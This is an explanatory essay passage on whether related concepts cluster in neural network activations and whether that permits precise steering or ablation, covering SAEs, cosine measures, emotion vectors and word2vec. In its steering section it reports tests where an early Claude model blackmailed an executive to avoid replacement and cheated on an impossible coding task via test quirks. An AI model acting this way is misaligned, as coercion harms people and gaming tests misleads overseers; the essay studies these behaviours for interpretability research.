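# Clustering of related concepts in neural networks, and whether it allows precise interventions

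## What does it mean for two concepts to be close, and for an intervention to be precise?

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers, and it tends to produce similar lists for things that people regard as related. In a language model, the numbers for fear resemble those for anxiety. In a network that processes colours, red is near orange. This arrangement appeals to people who want to change what a trained network does. If a developer could find the region where a model represents deception and alter the model only there, the model might lose that one behaviour and keep all its other abilities.

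In *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, Sandy Fraser (2025) trained a network on colours and wrote that the resulting structure put related concepts near each other, "potentially enabling more precise interventions". The "potentially" is important because the network had only a few hundred parameters, and colour has a natural geometry that the concepts of language may not share.

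For clustering to allow precise interventions, two concepts have to lie close together in the network, acting on their representation has to change the network's behaviour, and it has to change only the intended behaviour. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims with a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Showing that changing A changes B is a higher rung than observing that A goes with B, and evidence from a lower rung isn't enough to support a claim on a higher one. The paper's running example is refusal. Even if activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, altering them may not make it refuse. And if altering them does work on the prompts that researchers tried, it may still fail on new ones.

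### Activations and concept directions

At each layer, a network computes a vector of numbers for the current input, called the activation and written h below. Modern language models are transformers, in which all the layers work on one running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. This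 is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in single coordinates.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and its strength to how far the activation extends along that direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combines this with the superposition hypothesis, under which networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. High-dimensional spaces contain many such directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, for example, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value (one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions). Because the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, even unrelated concepts can overlap a little.

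The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the average activation on texts that express the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) derived a direction, or vector, for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on short stories the model had written about characters experiencing that emotion. Similar emotions had similar vectors. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate at which an early version of the model blackmailed someone in a test scenario above its baseline of 22%. Neither result shows whether adding the vector changes only desperation.

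A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that computes w·h + b from an activation h to detect whether a concept is present. Its weights w have the same number of entries as a steering vector v, which is added to an activation, and people often use one in place of the other. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different kinds of object. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the space, a steering vector becomes Av, while a probe's weights must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same answers. The two rules agree for rotations but disagree for most other changes of coordinates. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) likewise argues that adding a probe's weights to an activation is strictly valid only where the geometry is Euclidean.

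Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) keep reading and writing apart by design. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry, or feature:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

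ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the vector that detects feature i, and the decoder direction dᵢ is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The terms bᵢ and c are learned constants. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which pushes most of the strengths zᵢ to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may still miss a good deal.

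One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar bridges and other monuments. But SAEs often divide a concept among several similar features, which is called feature splitting. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) treat this as a reason to look at a feature's neighbours. A single feature's detecting and writing vectors can also point in different directions. The median cosine between them was only 0.5 in an older, small-scale replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*.

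### Two kinds of closeness

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which ignores their lengths. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Researchers can compare the activations that two inputs produce, or the directions they have assigned to two concepts. They describe both as "similar representations", but the two comparisons can give very different numbers.

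Activations are close in cosine similarity almost regardless of content. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random activations, depending on the model, at the layers it examined. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), cosines between activations for unrelated questions exceeded 0.90 in several Qwen models. The cosines are high because activations share a large offset from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) traces this offset through two models by averaging the activations for each token type. At the last layer of GPT-2, the centre of these averages is 379 units from the origin, and the average for a typical token type is only about 0.3 times that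 distance from the centre. If two activations share an offset of length 1 and each differs from it by 0.3 in an unrelated direction, their cosine is 1/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.92, even if they share no meaning.

Because activations share a common offset, a raw cosine of 0.9 between two of them is weak evidence that they represent related concepts. Researchers correct for this by subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosine, or by subtracting the cosine that unrelated inputs produce. A direction computed as the difference between two average activations avoids the problem, because the offset cancels.

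The direction for a concept changes from layer to layer, which can make comparisons between directions misleading. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the cosine between most steering directions and the same concept's direction at another layer fell from about 0.5 when the layers were two apart to near chance when they were eight apart. Comparing fear at layer 10 with anxiety at layer 18 would therefore be close to meaningless. Averaging each direction over many layers before comparing them is also a problem, because it changed the results in that study roughly eightfold.

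The choice of measure matters too. Cosine presupposes a particular geometry, as Yao and colleagues stress, and the linear representation hypothesis doesn't supply one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well probes for truthfulness trained in one domain worked in another. Plain cosine between the probes' weights accounted for 56% of the variation in performance, while a cosine that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it accounted for 98%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively used fewer than 100, so plain cosine mostly reflected dimensions along which the activations barely vary.

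One can even choose a geometry to fit the concepts. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a "causal inner product", which measures angles so that concepts that don't interfere with each other are perpendicular. A right angle in that geometry is supposed to guarantee non-interference, which an ordinary cosine of zero does not. For SAE features, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares decoder directions by their cosine, and mentions an alternative that counts how often two features are active on the same text. The two measures can give different results, since a pair of features might regularly appear together and still push the activation in different directions.

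### What counts as a precise intervention

Steering changes an activation while the model runs, and leaves the weights alone. In its basic form it adds a multiple of a concept direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Ablation by projection removes a direction instead:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

This formula requires v to have length 1. The dot product h·v is then the component of h along v, and after the subtraction that component is zero. Steering gives every input the same push, while projection takes away only what is there. (Ablation can also mean switching off an SAE feature or deleting weights.)

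A precise intervention must change the target concept and leave other concepts, related and unrelated, as they were unless they ought to change. It must do both even in contexts that nobody used to design it. A change in something that should have stayed the same is an off-target effect. An intervention's selectivity is the size of its intended effect relative to its off-target effects.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned tests like these into a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. A researcher first proposes that a certain part of the activation encodes, say, a city's continent. As the model processes "Paris is in the continent of", the researcher replaces that part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The intervention succeeds if the answer becomes "Asia", and the "Cause" score is the share of such successes. The researcher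 then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French". The "Iso" score is the share of other attributes that stay unchanged. The benchmark averages the two scores and holds back some entities and phrasings for testing.

The condition "unless they ought to change" is hard to apply. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country entails its continent, so an intervention that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia. Yet under the Iso formula as written, an intervention on the country gets a full score only if Paris stays in Europe. No formula can settle in general which changes are damage and which are consequences of the intervention, so someone has to decide before running the experiment.

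*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides the requirement that steering change nothing else into three parts. Its example is a model that refuses harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering is effective if the model starts to answer these requests. It has general specificity if the model stays fluent and keeps its scores on unrelated benchmarks, control specificity if the model still refuses requests that really are harmful, and robust specificity if it does so even when the prompts are unfamiliar or adversarial. Of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks the paper lists, most checked fluency or general performance at best, and only two checked closely related behaviour to any degree. This gap matters for the question of clustering because closely related behaviours are the ones that lie near the behaviour being steered.

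### What overlap does to an intervention

Let f and g be the directions for two related concepts, fear and anxiety for instance. Both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, so f·g = 0.6. Steering towards fear with strength 5 gives h′ = h + 5f. The component of the new activation along g is

h′·g = h·g + 5(f·g) = h·g + 3

The push towards fear has raised the anxiety component by 3, although nobody asked for that.

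Now take an activation that is pure anxiety, h = g, and project fear out of it. The result is g − 0.6f, and its component along g is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Removing fear has removed 36% of the anxiety. The same arithmetic works for any cosine:

| Cosine between f and g | Rise along g after adding 5f | Part of g left after projecting out f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
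| 0.6 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.19 |

The spill from steering grows in proportion to the cosine, and the loss from projection grows with its square. Projection therefore affects distant concepts much less than steering does. Fraser's follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), reports the squared relation in a real but very small network. After Fraser projected out red, the error on each colour tracked the square of its cosine to red.

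One can try to avoid the spill by subtracting the overlap first, and Goyal and Daumé test a method of this kind. The vector f − 0.6g is perpendicular to g, so adding it leaves the anxiety component unchanged. But it also pushes less strongly towards fear, so raising the fear component by 5 takes a total push of length 6.25 instead of 5, and at a cosine of 0.9 it would take about 11.5. Long pushes are risky because steering too strongly tends to make a model's text incoherent. And if fear and anxiety overlap because they share part of their meaning, such as the expectation of something bad, the corrected vector represents fear without that part.

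If we consider only geometry, closeness makes it harder to change one concept without changing its neighbour, but easier to change a whole family of concepts with a single intervention. Fraser seems to have had something like this in mind, since the ideal result of suppressing red was to affect the colours next to red as well, but not blue. Whether such an intervention counts as precise depends on whether the neighbours were part of the target.

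These calculations describe a single layer, but the effect on behaviour depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output, and steering them had no effect. Across 24 families of concepts, a measure of that alignment predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. So 3 extra units along g might change a model's answers a great deal or not at all.

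*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) claims only that concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering vector may stay unchanged and that entangled ones can move. The cosine is a poor guide to how much they move. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of steering on 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, and the plain cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation. One reason is that the cosine is symmetric, while the effects of steering sometimes are not. In some pairs, steering one behaviour strengthened the other, but steering the other weakened the first.

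## Do related concepts end up close together?

Researchers noticed related concepts clustering in small systems years before large language models existed. In 2013 a group at Google released word2vec, which learns one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other. A year later a group at Stanford released GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur together. In both, a word's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity are mostly related words. For example, GloVe puts "toad" and "lizard" near "frog".

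Words with nearby vectors can be related without having similar meanings. Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" tend to be close together because they appear in similar sentences. A word with two meanings also has only one vector. Because these vectors come from a fixed lookup table, they don't show what a network computes while it processes a sentence, and steering has to change that computation.

### Neighbourhoods in a dictionary of features

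Templeton and colleagues compared the decoder directions of SAE features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet to see which features lie close together. The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature respond to other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, are further still. Near a feature for immunology, they found groups of features for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, antibodies and vaccines. Features for legal and social immunity were in the same neighbourhood but well apart from the rest, and may be there as much because of the shared word as because of any shared meaning.

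The features near a feature for inner conflict didn't separate into clean groups, but those about balancing trade-offs were closer to those about legal conflict than to those about guilt and reluctance.

This evidence is hard to weigh because it comes from reading a few chosen neighbourhoods. Templeton and colleagues don't report how often a feature's nearest neighbour is unrelated to it. The labels are another problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers name features after their strongest examples, and that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues agree that features become less specific as they activate more weakly, but argue that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Even so, anyone who uses labels to decide whether two features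 are related is comparing only their strongest examples.

Feature splitting also makes a feature's neighbourhood depend on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one, all close to the original direction. In the largest dictionary, the nearest neighbours of a San Francisco feature may therefore be other San Francisco features. The larger dictionaries also contain groups of features that the smallest one lacks, such as a group about earthquakes.

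Even the largest dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimate that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. A map of neighbourhoods therefore shows common concepts in much more detail than rare ones, which makes it less useful for finding rare and dangerous behaviours.

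*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) put the idea to a proper test. It started from how often SAE features are active together, which it measured in several ways. The best of them was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁. n₀. n.₁ n.₀)

Here n₁₁ counts the texts in which both features are active, n₀₀ those in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those in which only one is. The terms under the root are the totals for each feature separately. The study grouped features that occur together into a few large "lobes". It then trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction alone, and repeated this with random directions in place of the real ones. The real directions predicted the lobes significantly better than the random ones.

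So features that occur together tend to lie close together. This isn't true by definition, because nobody used the directions to define the lobes. But random directions are a weak baseline. They remove every regularity in the activations at once, including those unrelated to meaning, and comparing against them can't show how much of the effect comes from the network and how much from the SAE's training. A stronger test would train an SAE on artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones and measure how much of the effect remained.

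### Agreement with human judgements

Which concepts count as related is partly a matter of opinion, so it makes sense to ask people. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used a collection of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They compared the ratings with three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. For each concept they generated 400 sentences that contained it and drew 1,000 sentences about other concepts. They then treated every neuron as a detector and called it an "expert" on the concept if its activations separated the two sets well enough. The closeness of two concepts was the overlap between their sets of experts, A and B:

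J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On 1,000 word pairs, the rank correlation between this overlap and the human ratings was 0.70 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.79 for the largest (12 billion). The correlation between different people's ratings was 0.84, so the largest model came close to the level of agreement between people. Using the cosine between the models' final-layer vectors for single words instead gave correlations of at most 0.25.

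The large difference between these two measurements of the same networks doesn't come from the formula, because the results barely changed when Fedzechkina and colleagues tried a cosine between the neurons' detection scores. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the word vectors came from isolated words at the last layer, where the large offset that activations share can dominate a raw cosine. The experts came from hundreds of sentences, and sentences about beaches probably mention sand. A neuron that detects only sand could then qualify as an expert on beaches, which would make the two concepts look close even if the network represented them separately.

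The same study found signs of a hierarchy. Of the neurons that were experts on all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts on "animal", compared with at most 8% in two baselines. The figure for sports was 76%. If this result is correct, an intervention on the shared neurons would affect a whole category.

### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed modern case is Anthropic's study of emotion concepts from April 2026. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey fear through shallow breathing and a dropped coffee cup, for example. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its residual stream activations over each story, starting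 at the 50th token so that the emotion had time to become apparent. If m(e) is the average over all stories for emotion e, and m is the average over all emotions, the raw emotion vector is

v(e) = m(e) − m

The researchers then collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions of variation, keeping enough to account for half the variance. They projected these directions out of every emotion vector, which was meant to remove the effects of things like topic and style. The main findings held without this step.

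Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The cosine was high between the vectors for fear and anxiety, joy and excitement, and sadness and grief. It was negative between those for joy and sadness. Because m was subtracted, a negative cosine means that two emotions differ from the average emotion in opposite ways. They may not be opposites when measured from neutral text.

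K-means, a standard clustering method, sorted the vectors into ten groups, including "Hostile Anger", "Peaceful Contentment" and "Exuberant Joy". Some groups mix quite different emotions. The largest, "Fear and Overwhelm", has 41 members and includes "amazed" and "awestruck" alongside "terrified", while "Despair and Shame" includes "nostalgic" and "infatuated". K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, even if the data have no natural groups, so the number ten has no significance.

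The overall layout of the emotion vectors is more informative. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation among the emotion vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and roughly separated calm, reflective states from agitated ones. Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant they are (valence) and how intense they are (arousal). Anthropic could compare the components with human ratings for 45 of the emotions. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. The pattern of similarities among the vectors was also fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

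### How much of this comes from the stories?

Anthropic's researchers didn't find the geometry surprising and treated it as a sanity check. They expected that a simple text-embedding model, applied to the stories or even just to the emotion words, might show something similar. An emotion vector is an average over texts, so if frightened and anxious characters behave alike in the stories, the two averages will be close in almost any system that registers which words a text contains.

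When the researchers changed only the dose in a prompt about taking a painkiller, from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. This is some evidence that the vectors track meaning and not just vocabulary, though it doesn't show that meaning produced the distances between them.

*Gemotions* helps separate the possibilities. It repeated the procedure with 171,000 stories on another model, Google's open Gemma 4 31B, compressed to run on a single graphics card. A different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, wrote the stories, so the results can't depend on a network processing its own prose. The paper documents the geometry well, with figures for eleven layers. Valence was again the main axis, accounting for 32% to 39% of the variance at every layer examined. Arousal replicated only partly, because the second axis ran from stubborn and vindictive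 to serene and nostalgic, which *Gemotions* couldn't match to arousal.

Valence was already dominant at layer 5 of 60, before the network had done much processing. This would be expected if a good part of the structure came from the stories' vocabulary.

The highest cosines in the replication were between near-synonyms: 0.974 for "afraid" and "scared", and 0.966 for "grateful" and "thankful". These are weak evidence that different concepts lie close together. The instructions for the "afraid" and "scared" stories differed only in that word, and the two words mean practically the same thing, so the comparison comes close to measuring one concept twice. The 0.97 is better read as a sign that the method gives consistent results.

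The match with human psychology also has limits. The ratings record how people describe emotion words, and language models learn from such descriptions, so the match may partly reflect the training text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that neuroscientists find variable patterns of brain activity for a given human emotion, which fits poorly with one consistent vector per emotion.

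### One emotion, several directions

Even within the model, the vector for an emotion depends on how it is computed. Anthropic generated dialogues in which each speaker had a separately chosen emotion, then computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, but the cosine similarities among all 171 emotions followed much the same pattern in both sets. Fear, for example, is close to anxiety within each set, even though the two fear vectors are far apart.

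The current-speaker vectors closest to the vector for the other speaker's anger were "sorry" (0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33), which look more like responses to anger than forms of it. Anthropic also found vectors for emotions that a situation implies but nobody expresses, as when someone says "I'm fine" after bad news. These had very low cosine similarity to the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

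This is a problem for attempts to remove a concept by finding a single place for it in the network. Projecting out a direction barely affects anything perpendicular to it, so removing the ordinary anger vector would leave the other two almost intact.

### Steering with the emotion vectors

The evidence so far concerns only where the vectors lie. Anthropic also added them to the model's activations, at strengths set as a fraction of the residual stream's average length. In the blackmail test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant, which learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In a coding test, the model had to write an impossibly fast list-summing function, and could pass only by exploiting a quirk of the test cases. *Gemotions* ran the blackmail scenario on Gemma, with 100 trials per condition.

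| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail, Claude | Cheating on the coding task, Claude | Blackmail, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% | 86% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% | 89% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% | 91% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Steering has large effects in Claude. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Steering also changed which of 64 activities the model preferred. On a scale like the one used to rank chess players, the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the activities it was applied to by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

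The Gemma results are much weaker evidence. They point in the expected direction, but with 100 trials per condition, even the widest gap, between 82% and 91%, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. No condition differs clearly from the 86% baseline. *Gemotions* presents these results as demonstrating causal influence, but the replication supports the geometry and leaves open whether the steering works.

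Anthropic ran a small test of whether steering with one emotion vector also affects neighbouring emotions. The researchers steered with twelve of the vectors and measured how each changed the probability that the model's next word would name each of the twelve emotions. When the model was completing "He feels", the matching word became more likely and the others less likely. When it was completing "I feel", some related words also became more likely. The "loving" vector also raised the probability of "happy", "proud" and "inspired", and the "desperate" vector also raised that of "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous". The size of this effect on related words is unclear, since the text presents it as a finding while the figure's caption describes almost no change in the other words.

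This measures off-target effects, but it covers only single words, and the twelve emotions are mostly quite distinct. The strength was 0.5, ten times that used for the blackmail results in the table. The measurement can't establish whether the intervention that caused blackmail acted through desperation alone or also through fear and anger.

The behavioural tests give a more direct reason not to infer effects from closeness. "Sad" and "desperate" belong to the same cluster, one of ten, yet steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail, while steering towards "sad" lowered it. Steering towards "happy", at the other end of the valence axis, also lowered it. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently because the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Knowing that two concepts share a cluster therefore isn't enough to predict even the direction of their effects.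 Very close neighbours may still behave alike, since the cluster containing "sad" and "desperate" is broad, with 32 members.

### How far can one trust a measured distance?

All these results depend on cosine similarity, and in some systems a cosine is close to arbitrary. Many recommendation systems, for example, use two sets of vectors only by taking dot products between them. Tripling the first coordinate of every vector in one set and dividing it by three in the other leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines within each set. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but after the tripling they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives −0.8. Harald Steck and colleagues made this argument in 2024 for simple linear models, where the training objective may not determine which version the model learns.

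Cosine similarity is somewhat better defined in transformers. Most of them rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer, so stretching the stream unevenly would generally change the result. Rotations still make no difference to the model, but they don't change cosines either. The cosine between two directions in a transformer is therefore a definite property of the network, though it may not be the property that matters for the network's behaviour.

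Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, who proposed the causal inner product, tried to derive a better measure from the model itself. Their version uses the vectors with which a model scores each possible next token:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Here a and b are directions among those vectors, and Σ is the vectors' covariance. The formula gives less weight to dimensions along which the vectors vary a lot. A plain cosine doesn't, so a few dominant dimensions can largely determine its value. Subtracting the mean fixes this when a dominant dimension has nearly the same value on every input. If it swings between large positive and negative values, it must also be rescaled.

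The cosine between two emotion vectors is better compared with the cosines of other emotion pairs than with those of random directions. Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so two random directions in it would typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in absolute value. Emotion vectors vary mostly along a few directions. *Gemotions* reports that at layer 40 the first principal component accounts for 37% of their variance, and the first five for 70%. If the vectors have similar lengths, the average squared cosine over all pairs is Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of variance along component k. With the reported shares, this sum is about 0.17, so a typical pair of emotions has a cosine of roughly 0.4, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.4 between fear and anxiety would therefore be ordinary for two emotions, even though it is thirty times the typical value for random directions.

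Flat maps can mislead even more than single numbers. A plot of Claude's emotion vectors along the first two components shows 41% of their variance, so two emotions that coincide on the plot may differ greatly in the other 59%. Both Anthropic and Templeton and colleagues also used UMAP, which is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby but preserves larger distances much less faithfully. No method can avoid distortion entirely, because at most three points on a flat page can all be equally far from each other. Ten mutually perpendicular directions are all equally far apart, so some pairs will be closer than others on any flat map of them.

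This matters little for the emotion clusters, because Anthropic ran k-means on the vectors themselves and used UMAP only for display. It matters more for the immunology neighbourhood, because Templeton and colleagues describe its groups partly by their positions in the figure.

### What is the right unit?

To measure the distance between two concepts, one must first decide what in the network represents a concept. SAEs of different sizes can represent the same concept with different features, as the San Francisco features show. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units. When they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". On that view, Einstein lies near other scientists because their directions share a component.

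Some split features may not be separate concepts. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes curved structures that no single feature can represent, so several features each cover a part. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in one small area. The relative positions of such features therefore carry information. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives the example of the days of the week, which lie on a circle in order. A list of nearest neighbours would show that Tuesday is close to Wednesday, but not that the days form a circle.

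The other candidate is the neuron. Neurons have a special status that the coordinates of the residual stream lack, because a network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Templeton and colleagues still thought neurons were a poor unit. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and randomly sampled neurons were harder to interpret than randomly sampled features.

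The low correlations don't rule out neurons being understandable, though. A concept can involve many neurons, and then no single neuron will match its feature well, even if each one is understandable by itself.

If neurons are the better unit, then "close" should mean something like "uses many of the same neurons", which is what Fedzechkina and colleagues measured. This definition is useful in practice because it identifies the neurons that two concepts share, where changing one concept risks changing the other.

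### Checks for a claim of clustering

Because the results depend so much on the method, a claim that related concepts cluster needs a null model, an estimate of how close the same method would place unrelated concepts. At minimum, the comparison should be with random directions. For emotions, a better baseline is the typical pair of emotions, and better still is the same analysis run on simple word counts from the stories. If the word counts gave the same clusters, the clusters would be evidence about the stories rather than the network.

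The result should also hold under a second metric, such as a cosine that corrects for how much the activations vary along each dimension. A correction like this made a large difference in the work on truthfulness probes discussed earlier, but the main results of the emotion study and its replication use uncorrected cosines.

Finally, the neighbours should reappear in a second dictionary, preferably one of a different size or from a separate training run. Vectors computed from averages should have the same neighbours when computed from a second set of texts. The emotion study's pattern of similarities reappeared when the researchers replaced stories with dialogues, and the valence axis reappeared in a different company's model, using stories written by a third model. But the dialogue vectors pointed in partly different directions from the story vectors, so a researcher who confirms that fear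 lies near anxiety still has to find out which fear vector the behaviour depends on.

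## Why does training place related concepts together?

A language model learns to predict text without being told which concepts are related. Words that occur in similar contexts require similar predictions. The distributional hypothesis, which researchers credit to the linguist Zellig Harris, holds that such words also have similar meanings. If "fear" and "anxiety" tend to occur near "heart", "night" and "worry", a single vector would predict the neighbours of either word fairly well, so training does little to separate their vectors.

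### From word counts to vectors

The mechanism is easiest to follow in word2vec, because one can calculate what it learns. Its most popular version, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns two vectors for each word, w for the word itself and c for the word as a neighbour, or context, of other words. The model's estimate of the probability that a word and a context really occurred together is σ(w·c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training raises this estimate for each pair from real text and lowers it for k pairs with randomly chosen contexts.

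In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this leads. Take one word and one context, and write x for w·c. Let n be the number of times the pair occurs in the text, and m the number of times it would occur by chance, given how common the word and the context are. The part of the training objective that involves this pair is

n log σ(x) + k m log σ(−x)

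At the maximum the derivative is zero, so n σ(−x) = k m σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives

w·c = log(n/m) − log k

The term log(n/m) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context, usually written log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))]. It is zero if the two occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Word2vec therefore behaves as if it had built a table of PMI values, subtracted log k from each, and split the table into word vectors and context vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries.

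A small example with invented counts shows how words end up close together. Each cell gives the number of times a word occurs near a context, followed by the PMI (base 2) in brackets.

| Word | Near "soup" | Near "verdict" | Near "fence" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40 (1.00) | 12 (−0.74) | 8 (−1.32) | 60 |
| cold | 40 (1.00) | 8 (−1.32) | 12 (−0.74) | 60 |
| guilty | 20 (−1.00) | 80 (1.00) | 20 (−1.00) | 120 |
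| wooden | 20 (−1.00) | 20 (−1.00) | 80 (1.00) | 120 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |

"Hot" accounts for 60 of the 360 pairs and "soup" for 120, so we would expect 60 × 120 / 360 = 20 pairs of "hot" with "soup" by chance. The table has 40, so their PMI is log₂(40/20) = 1. With k = 1 the shift disappears, and if the three context vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, each word's vector is its row of PMI values. The cosine between "hot" and "cold" is then 0.90, while every other pair of words has a negative cosine. The table doesn't record whether "hot" ever occurs next to "cold". The two words are close, despite being opposites, because they occur near the same third words.

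The derivation assumes that each dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which requires many dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, but word vectors typically have only a few hundred dimensions. Training therefore has to compress the table of PMI values, and it allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. *What the Vec?* (2018) describes the word vectors as projections of the rows of this table, and treats the shift by log k as an artefact of the algorithm. Levy and Goldberg thought it intuitive that words with similar contexts should get similar vectors, but knew of no formal proof.

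### What training learns first

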